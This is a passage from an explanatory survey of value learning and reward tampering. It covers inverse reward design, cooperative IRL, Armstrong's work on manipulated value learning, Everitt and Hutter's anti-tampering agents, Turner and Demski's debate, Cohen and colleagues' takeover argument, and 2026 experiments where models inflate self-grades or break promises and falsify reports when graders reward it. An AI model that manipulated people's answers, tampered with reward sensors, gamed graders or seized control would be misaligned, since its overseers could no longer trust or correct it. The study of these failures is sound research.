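In a simulated grid called Lavaland, a robot using the combined method went around the lava, while a robot that took Alice's reward literally went straight through it. The combined method also avoided lava when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had to work from raw features. In another version, two sensors that had always agreed during training disagreed about some squares, which one identified as grass and the other as the target. The literal robot went to those squares, while the robot using the combined method chose a target on which both sensors agreed.

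A robot cautious enough to avoid unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar but harmless carpet. The method also takes a lot of computation, because to find $\tilde{Z}(w)$ exactly, the robot would have to work out how it would have behaved under every reward function Alice might have written. One shortcut is to pretend that Alice demonstrated the behaviour $\beta$ times and then apply inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour.

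Inverse reward design makes hand-written rewards less dangerous because the designer's first attempt doesn't have to be final. But it assumes the designer has a definite goal in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the true reward as something the designer "knows implicitly". That reward must also be among the robot's candidates. If the candidates only consider terrain and Alice also cares about noise, the robot will never learn that she does.

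### Learning from a person who teaches

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person's behaviour as the evidence. It describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$ that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot aims to maximize the human's reward, so if it sees someone reach for coffee in the morning, it learns to bring them coffee rather than to want coffee for itself.

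Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, which is a poor assumption about teachers. Someone who makes coffee efficiently won't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. In the cooperative game, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to ask, because both benefit when the robot learns $\theta$.

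In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between zero and one. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples, and the robot starts out thinking that all values are equally likely. An expert acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5, guess 0.25 on average, and make 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, the first step is worth only 1. But a robot that expects expert behaviour will infer that the human values both equally, because otherwise an expert would have made two of the same kind. It will then make 50 of each, for a total of 51,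 which is over 4 more than when the human starts with two staples.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects them. They also show that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent. The robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$, not everything the human did. The reduced problem can still be very hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) called such games intractable up to that point and offered a faster method.

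The theory describes the best the pair could do if they agreed on their strategies in advance, which people and robots can rarely do. It also treats $\theta$ as fixed, so the robot in this game can learn what the human wants but can't change it.

### A robot that asks leading questions

A robot that learns from people can often influence what they tell it. Suppose a robot is about to make somebody a drink and thinks they are equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 10 if it's coffee and 4 if it's tea, perhaps because the robot makes better coffee. The wrong drink is worth nothing. The robot can serve coffee straight away, ask an open question, or ask a leading question to which people always answer "coffee".

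| Plan | Value to a naive learner | Value if the robot counts what the person wanted beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Serve coffee without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Ask openly, then serve the answer | 7 | 7 |
| Ask the leading question, then serve coffee | 10 | 5 |

The open question is worth 7 because the robot serves the right drink either way, earning 10 half the time and 4 the other half. The leading question is worth 5. Its answer would be the same whatever the person wanted, so it gives the robot no information, and the robot would serve coffee to someone who has an even chance of wanting tea. The naive learner values the leading question at 10 because it treats any answer as settling the matter, and so expects the question to make coffee the right drink.

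The naive learner applies Dewey's formula correctly and doesn't tamper with its utility function or its rule for weighing evidence, but that rule takes the answer at face value. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) calls this kind of manipulation "motivated value selection". He points out that a robot could do it subtly, by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired or using ambiguous words. It could also bribe people, threaten them or send itself the answers.

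A badly designed learner may instead avoid asking. Suppose the robot judges its later choices by its present beliefs. If it asks and hears "tea", it will serve tea, which by those beliefs has only an even chance of being right and is worth 2. If it hears "coffee", it will serve coffee, worth 5. Asking is then worth 3.5 on average, but serving coffee at once is worth 5, so the robot doesn't ask.

Using the robot's future beliefs doesn't entirely solve the problem. Suppose the robot has overheard enough to know that the answer would be "tea", but its rule counts only direct answers. Asking would lead to tea, worth 4. As long as it doesn't ask, it can keep treating the two drinks as equally likely and serve coffee, worth 5. In Armstrong's version, an agent unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people can make one cake or cause three deaths. It knows that people would tell it to bake the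 cake if it asked, so it kills three people without asking.

Armstrong's remedy is a principle he calls "conservation of expected ethics". The agent must not be able to change, by any action $a$, the average probability it expects to assign later to a utility function $u$ being the correct one, $C(u)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(C(u) \mid a)\right] = P(C(u))$$

An open question satisfies this rule because the robot expects the answer to move the probability of coffee to one or zero equally often, which keeps the average at one half. The leading question always moves the probability to one, so it breaks the rule.

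The condition must also hold given any further fact. Suppose a reliable informant will tell the robot that the person wants whichever drink is harder to make. This information favours neither tea nor coffee in advance, but a robot that wants an easy job would rather not hear it. Armstrong shows that under the stronger condition, an agent never has a reason to avoid or steer free information about its values. London and Mohseni (2025) approach the same question from decision theory in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. They extend the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, which Demski had recommended to Byrnes, to agents that refine their values, and prove a theorem about when such refinement is worthwhile.

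Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies his condition in general, so he also proposed a cruder method that compensates the agent for changing its goal. Suppose a robot pursuing coffee expects a utility of 10, and a signal will soon switch it to pursuing tea, where it expects 4. At the switch, the designers subtract 4 from its new utility and add the 10 it has lost. The robot expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to block the signal or to bring it about. It works for coffee until the switch, much like the TI-ignoring agent that walked past the technician. But Armstrong notes that the robot would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now, and that it may have no motive to keep its updating mechanism working.

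### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) later gave these faults precise names in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*. They define a learning process $\rho$ as a rule that assigns a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ to each reward function $R$ after each complete history $h$. These reward functions score whole histories, so they play the same part as Dewey's utility functions. The paper also defines two properties that a learning process should have.

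A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function is a fact about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. Formally, there must be some assignment $\eta$ of reward functions to environments $\mu$ such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The history matters only because it helps the agent work out which environment it is in.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change its expected outcome. That outcome is the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, and it must be the same whatever policy the agent follows from any point on. The naive tea-and-coffee robot fails this test because an open question leads, on average, to an even mixture of the two goals, while the leading question leads to coffee alone. If the robot instead tries to learn what the person wanted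 before it asked, its learning is uninfluenceable and therefore unriggable.

An unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and normally it is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards. The swap doesn't affect the average, since the agent still has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win or a black one, so the process is unriggable. But the agent is now always rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning, so it learns the opposite of what its designers intended.

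"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" proves that for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, if we allow a large enough set of possible environments. In its running example, a child lets a parent's answer settle whether to become a banker or a doctor. Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, so the process is unriggable because choosing whom to ask doesn't shift the odds. But it is influenceable, because if the parents disagree, that choice decides the child's career. To make an equivalent process in which the parents' answers fix the goal in advance, we can say that when they disagree, the right reward function is half banker and half doctor. When both say "banker", it must then be one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. This keeps the expected reward function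 equal to the banker's after one parent says "banker", but nobody would have chosen such a goal for the child.

An agent may also choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the leading question takes time and reduces the reward by 1, whichever drink the person wants. Serving coffee at once would earn 10 instead of 9 if the person wants coffee, and 0 instead of −1 if the person wants tea. The naive robot still asks first, because it values asking first at 9 and serving coffee at once at only 5. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a choice. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of its reward functions will lead the agent to make one.

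They tested this in a small grid with the child's two parents. The agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. The mother's answer counts as the correct one. A standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first and gives the two careers equal weight if it asks neither. A "counterfactual" agent uses the answer it would have received if it had gone straight to the mother. The agents learned by trial and error, and their best policies earned the following true rewards:

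| What the parents would answer | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

In the last two cases, the standard agent rated its own policies at 4.9 and 5.2, so nobody would have noticed the problem from those ratings.

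The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to instructions in an envelope. An agent that must maximize whatever reward someone will write in the envelope an hour from now can write the instructions itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead maximize the reward someone would have written had nobody switched it on. But the agent then has to work out what people would have written in a world that never existed. If the designers realize an hour later that they made a mistake, writing a correction will help only if it tells the agent something about that other world.

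Armstrong and colleagues accept that this is a serious drawback. They say that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make a process uninfluenceable, the designers must settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Value reinforcement learning

Counterfactuals are one way to stop an agent from choosing its own evidence. Everitt and Hutter instead forbid certain actions. In their "value reinforcement learning", a principal, such as a chess referee, observes the state of the world and issues a reward equal to that state's true utility. This signal may be corrupted before it reaches the agent, for example if the agent has altered its sensor. The agent uses the reward it observes to update its beliefs about the true utility function.

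Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further restrictions, an agent that treats rewards as evidence about an unknown goal values each action exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer would. Suppose a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that it is worth 1. The agent can aim for a neutral position, worth 0 on both hypotheses, or it can lose on purpose and tamper with its sensor so that it shows 1. It would take a reward of 1 after a loss as conclusive evidence that losing is worth 1, so it expects a utility of 1 from losing and tampering, and chooses that over the neutral position.

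Under the restriction, the agent predicts what its sensor will show and, given its present beliefs about the utility function, what an honest principal would report. It may take an action only if the two predictions match in every state the action could lead to. In the chess example, the agent is certain that the altered sensor will show 1 after a loss, but it gives only a one-in-three chance that an honest referee would report 1, so it can't take that action. Among the actions it can take, losing is worth $-2/3 + 1/3 = -1/3$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

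Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction, the agent values an action $a$ by

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$ and $C(u)$ is the agent's present probability for the utility function $u$. The observed reward no longer appears, so there is nothing to gain by corrupting it. The agent can still learn from the rewards it gets. They compare this to looking in the fridge. The decision to look shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

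The main attraction of this method is that designers don't have to list the forbidden ways of tampering. In a toy world with 20 states, the ordinary reward maximizer always chose a fault that made its sensor show the highest reward. Under most settings, every action available to the restricted agent left its sensor intact.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences as an open question. The designers must also ensure that the two forecasts agree whenever the sensor is working properly. The restriction also doesn't rule out every fault. In the chess example, the agent is still allowed to make its sensor always show 0, because that reading wouldn't favour either hypothesis. It has no incentive to do this, but it would stop learning if it did.

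### Decoupled feedback

How the agent gets feedback also matters. In *Robust Delegation*, Demski and Garrabrant point to 2017 work by Everitt and others on corrupted reward channels. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns how good a state is only from the reward it gets there. A state in which the sensor is broken can therefore appear good to the agent, because the same fault that makes the state bad also makes its reward high. With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn about a state from a different state, for example by asking a person about it before going there.

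Suppose at most two states in an environment give false reports. If five different states report on the kitchen, at least three of the reports are true, so the agent can trust the majority. But if the only report on the kitchen comes from the kitchen itself, the agent can't discover that the report is false by spending more time there.

In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and others at DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called decoupled approval. The agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it draws independently from the same policy. Suppose our drinks robot flatters people, and flattery makes them approve of everything. In ordinary training, the robot flatters someone, gets a high rating and learns to flatter more. With decoupled approval, it flatters someone and then asks about a randomly chosen action, such as serving tea. The rating is still too high, but it applies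 to the action the robot asked about, and over many trials the inflated ratings don't favour any particular action.

This removes the incentive to corrupt the feedback, but it doesn't repair feedback that has already been corrupted. If the robot accidentally makes someone permanently agreeable, all that person's later ratings are useless. The method also needs people who can judge an action they haven't seen carried out. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in whatever provides the evidence about its goal.

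### The hard problem of wireheading

In the tea-and-coffee example, we could easily say that the robot should go by what the person wanted beforehand, because the leading question changed only their answer. But a more persuasive robot might make the person really want coffee. If it goes by the new wish, it has an incentive to change people's wishes, but if it goes only by the old one, it will serve tea to someone who has tried both and sincerely changed their mind. To tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion, the robot needs a standard that people themselves find hard to state.

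This is a case of Demski's hard problem of wireheading, in which designers have no utility function that the agent could use to evaluate imagined futures. Dewey suggested making the agent uncertain about the utility function, but Demski doubts that this is enough, since it isn't obvious how to set up the uncertainty correctly. Demski thinks cooperative inverse reinforcement learning helps with part of the problem, but it still needs a way to identify the human in the robot's world model and to account for the human's irrationality.

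Demski sees the hard problem as another case of the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. We have some idea how to build an agent that maximizes "human values", meaning whatever it finds where it looks for them, but we don't know how to build one that maximizes human values themselves. He knows of no fix for this problem as simple as switching to an observation-utility agent.

Even an agent with a fixed utility function can face the hard problem if the function is too difficult to calculate. Demski imagines an AI whose goal is to do what an ideal human society would decide after long deliberation. The AI can't simulate such a society in full, so it has to estimate what the society would conclude. Suppose the AI realizes that the society would run a simulation of the real world containing an exact copy of the AI, and that the copy could break out and take control of the deliberations.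 The copy makes the same decisions as the AI, so by deciding to take over, the AI could make the society's verdict easy to satisfy without anyone tampering with its code or sensors.

Demski tentatively suggests that the AI should ignore any influence its decisions have on its own utility function and consider only their effects on the real world. As in Armstrong's indifference and the counterfactual method, the agent disregards one way its choices could affect its goal. The forum post on value learners suggests something similar, a model of future value updates that leaves out the agent's influence on them, though it says this looks like "a sort of weird doublethink". It also suggests testing any proposed design by asking whether the AI would press a magic button that rewrites people's brains.

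### Learning normativity

All these designs still have a fixed part that the agent trusts completely. In Dewey's design, it is the rule for weighing evidence. In inverse reward design, it is the theory of how designers choose rewards, and for the counterfactual agent, it is the choice of whose answer counts. If the fixed part is wrong, the agent cannot learn this. In 2020, Demski proposed "learning normativity", a research agenda that aims to do without such a part.

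Demski compares learning human values to learning a language. Nobody has a complete definition of correct English. Teachers make mistakes, dictionaries differ and most speakers break their own rules, yet some usage is clearly better than other usage. A good student learns from all these sources and may eventually correct the teacher. Demski thinks a system that learns human values should similarly be able to treat any single piece of feedback as possibly wrong, and should not rely on being given a perfect measure of success.

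The doubt applies at every level of feedback. Designers can say something useful at each level, but they can't give a final answer at any of them. At the lowest level, someone tells the drinks robot that they want coffee. At the next, they tell it not to trust anything they say before breakfast, which is feedback about how to interpret feedback. Someone else may then tell the robot that this person exaggerates their bad mornings, which is feedback about how to learn such interpretations.

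Demski also wants people to be able to criticize how the system reached a conclusion. If the robot asks a leading question but happens to serve the right drink, a person should still be able to object to the question, and the robot should generalize from that objection to other kinds of manipulation. People should be able to criticize every part of the system, including the part that handles their objections.

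It is not yet clear that anyone can build this. There are infinitely many levels but people can give only limited feedback, so the system must apply what it learns at one level to the others. Demski's agenda leaves open how best to do so.

Two of his requirements are also in tension. The system should be free to reinterpret feedback completely, because people often say things they don't mean, but it must never be able to ignore people altogether. A robot with enough freedom could decide that "stop" means "carry on", then reinterpret every further protest the same way. Demski has sketched a design based on repeated quantilization that he hopes could meet both requirements. But quantilizers need a trustworthy starting distribution, and a system's starting assumptions affect how it interprets its first corrections.

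The agenda also conflicts with the result on riggable learning. Demski wants people to be able to correct the system at any level while it runs, but Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process that allows this will be riggable. The designers could prevent rigging by fixing in advance which corrections count, but nobody could then correct that rule.

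## Whether agents trained on reward come to pursue the reward signal

Dewey's case against reward maximizers assumes that an agent trained on rewards will want rewards. If so, a capable agent has a reason to seize the reward function calculator. If the agent instead learns to want the things that earned it reward, as Byrnes thinks more likely, seizing the calculator would only distract it. The danger of letting an agent learn its reward depends largely on which of these happens. For years, researchers had little besides theory to help them answer this, but experiments on language models now provide some evidence.

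### What a reward does to a network

In 2022, Alex Turner argued that reward shapes an agent's habits and need not become its goal. He was writing about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network directly after each attempt. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the network's parameters $\theta$ change like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

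Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. $\alpha$ is the step size, $r$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline, such as a running average of past rewards. If a robot that usually earns 2 puts a can in the bin and gets 5, the update makes that action more likely, with a weight of 3. If it gets 1, the update makes the action slightly less likely. The reward only determines the size and direction of the change. The network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input, predict it or have any concept of it.

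Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish away. While tidying, the robot is mostly processing information about rubbish, bins and its own arm, so the training updates strengthen those parts of its thinking. Later, the robot finds out about the button. Turner asks why it would want to press it. Doing so would make the robot more inclined to press it again, and a robot that cares about tidying can foresee that this would leave the room untidy.

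Turner points out that the theorems proving reinforcement learning ends in the policy with the highest reward require far more exploration than any real agent does. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually cross the world to take the most rewarding drug. He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward seekers because it selects for high reward. Training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, the agent may learn to seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care more about other things.

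Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He expects many agents to have a weaker desire for reward alongside their other goals, and he doesn't claim that reward optimizers are impossible. He suspects his conclusions also apply to many model-based agents, but thinks this depends on how much they search for plans while acting. His argument doesn't cover planners built to maximize predicted reward.

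### Demski's reply

Demski conceded that Dewey was wrong to treat reinforcement learners as reward seekers by definition. But he objected, much as he had to Byrnes, that feedback can never count against a hypothesis that correctly models the process producing the reward. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for tidying, the hypothesis "tidy rooms are good" predicts most of the rewards, but "whatever makes the person press the button is good" predicts all of them, including those given by mistake.

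Suppose a learner starts out a thousand times more confident in the tidying hypothesis than in the button hypothesis, but each mistaken reward is ten times more likely under the button hypothesis. After three mistakes the two are equally likely, and after six the button hypothesis is a thousand times more likely. More feedback of the same kind can't reverse this, because the button hypothesis predicts that feedback too.

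Turner answered that the order of training matters. An agent that comes to value tidying before it understands where its rewards come from may already have a goal to protect by the time it can form the button hypothesis. He therefore suggested keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do. Demski doubted that the order would matter enough.

Demski and Turner seem to have different learners in mind. Demski's argument works best for a learner that keeps comparing hypotheses and moves towards those that fit the data better. Turner's applies to a learner that mainly strengthens whatever it is already doing. A policy gradient update works more like the second, but this protects the agent only if it isn't already thinking about the reward. Once such thoughts influence its actions, training strengthens them whenever they help it obtain a faulty reward.

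Turner has since conceded that this is a problem for language models, which learn about reward and about AIs that seek it from pretraining text. Their computations may therefore involve the concept of reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and the updates could strengthen those computations. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

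### The argument from an agent that tests its goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, ask what a capable agent would do about an ambiguity like the one Demski described. Their agent plans over the long term and learns about its goal from its observations. If people send it a large reward because they are satisfied with something in the world, it may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, a conclusion that "no observation can refute".

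An agent that is unsure what determines its reward has a reason to run a test. Suppose people enter a number on a screen for how satisfied they are, and a camera reads the agent's reward off the screen. The reward might depend on the number on the screen or on the number the camera sees. To find out, the agent can hold a card with a 10 on it in front of the lens for one step. If honest work earns 5 per step, the agent loses at most 5 by running the test. If the reward follows the camera, the agent can collect an extra 5 on each of the next 1,000 steps, or 5,000 in total. The test is therefore worth running if the agent thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the reward follows the camera. If the test succeeds, the agent learns that it can get reward while ignoring the screen.

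The full argument has six assumptions. Michael Cohen later estimated how likely each is to fail, in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He deliberately erred toward optimism. His estimates apply to a future in which at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to avoid the assumptions.

| Assumption | Cohen's estimate of the chance that it fails |
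|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about how its environment works | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them | 40% that it fails for at least 40% of agents |
| It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended | 25% that it fails for at least 35% of agents |
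| Testing which goal is right costs little | 30% that it fails for at least 30% of agents |
| With enough possible actions, an agent can probably do whatever theory doesn't rule out | 15% that it fails for at least 10% of agents |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents if winning is possible | 5% that it fails for at least 1% of agents |

The last two assumptions are about whether people could stop the agent. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares stopping it to trying to beat AlphaGo at Go. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Cohen added up every route to survival he could think of, including laws against such agents, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more.

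The assumption about bias looks more doubtful here than the one about rational learning, although the latter is the weakest by Cohen's own figures. Turner and Byrnes both give reasons why an agent might strongly favour goals in the outside world over its reward signal. The camera example shows how strong that bias would have to be. An agent that is 99% sure the screen is what matters would still run the test, and a longer future would make the test worthwhile even for an agent that was more certain.

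Turner's objection also isn't limited to any one assumption. A robot that simply wants a tidy room isn't trying to find out what its reward depends on, so it has no reason to run the test. Cohen accepts that a chess program could earn high rewards by trying to win, without thinking about reward. But he describes an agent that keeps being given new video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it must treat reward as evidence of success, experiment to find out what produces it, and then do that. Cohen says this is deliberately optimizing reward, and that an agent that learns this strategy in games would try it elsewhere too.

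*When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's claim, includes a similar objection to his focus on model-free methods. REINFORCE doesn't model the environment or plan, but the network it trains may learn to do both, much as evolution, which doesn't plan, produced people who do. A network trained on enough unfamiliar tasks might therefore contain a planner that works out what is being rewarded and pursues it.

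These arguments are most convincing for agents that see their rewards while they work and must adapt to them. In much language model training, the score arrives only after the attempt ends, so the model can't use it to work out the task. An agent that pursues the score in an unfamiliar game may still have other goals outside the game, as people do.

People are also Turner's main evidence that reward seeking isn't inevitable, since most don't devote their lives to stimulating the brain's reward system. Cohen replies that this would be good evidence only if people got all their motives from reinforcement learning, but they also have instincts. For example, people feel attracted to others before any romantic experience. He suspects that similar instincts cancel out the urge to seek reward for its own sake, and an AI might not have them.

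### Telling a habit from a goal

Language models often get high scores in ways their designers didn't intend, for instance by writing a test's expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner argues that this is compatible with his view, because a model can learn such tricks without having the reward as its goal. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged a version of its model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. The model rewrote the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

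Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it pursues reward. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what it has read about AIs. It may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

It would be more informative to change what a model believes about its reward and see how its behaviour changes. This could separate a fixed habit of exploiting scorers from two other motives, doing whatever the scorer rewards and wanting the reward signal by any route:

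| What the model now believes | Fixed habit | Follows the scorer | Wants the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer rewards something different | Carries on as before | Switches | Switches |
| The scorer's verdict no longer affects the reward | Carries on as before | Still follows the scorer | Stops following the scorer |
| It can set the reward without satisfying the scorer | Carries on as before | Still satisfies the scorer | Sets the reward |

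Turner has said that a model would prove his prediction wrong if it chose a higher reward signal over completing its task, more than 70% of the time and in many different contexts, and tried to influence the signal itself. This tendency would also have to come from ordinary training, not from instructions or examples that taught the model to maximize reward.

### Models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests what happens when a model sets its own reward. The experiments used two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each training run used REINFORCE for 500 rounds on 100 examples.

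In the control condition, the reward was the true score for the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer between 0 and 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The "honest" and "selfgrade" conditions used the same prompts, so differences between them should come from the reward, not from grading.

Africa and Ting prove that the best policy in the selfgrade condition is always to award the top grade. If honest work can earn at most $r_{\text{task}}$ per step, a top grade earns at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ more than an honest one, so a limit of 0.2 gives an advantage of at least 0.8. The proof doesn't show that a model will learn this policy, but Llama came close. On the summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

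Grades for summaries exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest one. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to ordinary overconfidence. Part of it may come from ROUGE, the scoring method, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the excess was only about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition and near zero or negative in the honest one. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn to inflate its grades and still perform the task well.

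The experiment shows that letting a model set its own reward is a bad idea, but it doesn't show that the models were pursuing reward. REINFORCE made high grades more likely because they came with high rewards, which is how Turner says a habit forms. The update strengthened the summary along with the grade, so bad summaries with top grades became more likely too. Researchers could test for a goal by convincing the trained models that low grades now earned the reward. Models that kept giving themselves top grades would have learned only a habit. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might exploit their grades more subtly, or inflate them for other reasons, such as to influence whether a company deploys the models.

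### Changing what a model believes about its scorer

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI carried out the test in the first row of the table. They call the scorer a "grader" and define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They changed these beliefs by training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks.

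They could have described the grader in the prompt, but a model might not believe the description, or might realise it is being tested. In one of their transcripts, a model reasons that it should side with the users because graders will reward that. The model appears loyal to the users, even though it is acting for the reason the test is meant to detect.

The researchers began with harmless choices of programming style. In the language Python, a programmer can build a list with a compact "comprehension" or with a longer loop. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. One read that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other read the reverse. They measured the gap

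$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where the first term is how often the model uses style $f$ when the grader rewards it and the other party prefers the alternative. The second term is how often it uses $f$ when their preferences are swapped. If a model writes comprehensions 90% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. For most comparisons, they converted the rates to log-odds, because a style that a model already uses 97% of the time has little room to increase.

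To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points when the grader and the users disagreed. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

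They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run meant only to improve capabilities, with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of disagreement. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law.

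The later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, which should have affected those conflicts too. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

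The gap was also large when honesty was involved. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its work only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
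|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing. It became much more honest only when it learned that honesty was rewarded. The early and late checkpoints differed in a similar way in a task where the model could avoid a bad outcome by falsifying regulatory reports.

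The o3 checkpoints used new information about what was rewarded, and the late one used it more. This is hard to explain as a fixed habit of exploiting scorers. A model that had only learned to hard-code answers to tests would have no reason to change its quotation marks or keep its promises after reading about a grader. The results count against the idea that reinforcement learning on language models produces only habits tied to particular tasks.

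But the results don't show that the models pursued the reward signal. In the first row of the table, a model that treats the grader as the authority on good work behaves just like one that pursues a high number. None of these tasks tested whether a model would stop trying to satisfy the grader if it could set the number directly. Højmark and colleagues also say their measure can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that uses it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding further changes to itself. Testing the second and third rows of the table would require new experiments. Researchers could write documents saying that the grader's verdicts no longer affect training, or that anyone can edit the recorded score without changing the verdict.

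Højmark and colleagues also tested models that had been trained to cheat for reward. The average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat can therefore make a model follow the grader in unrelated choices, though the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

### Signs of reward-seeking in advanced models

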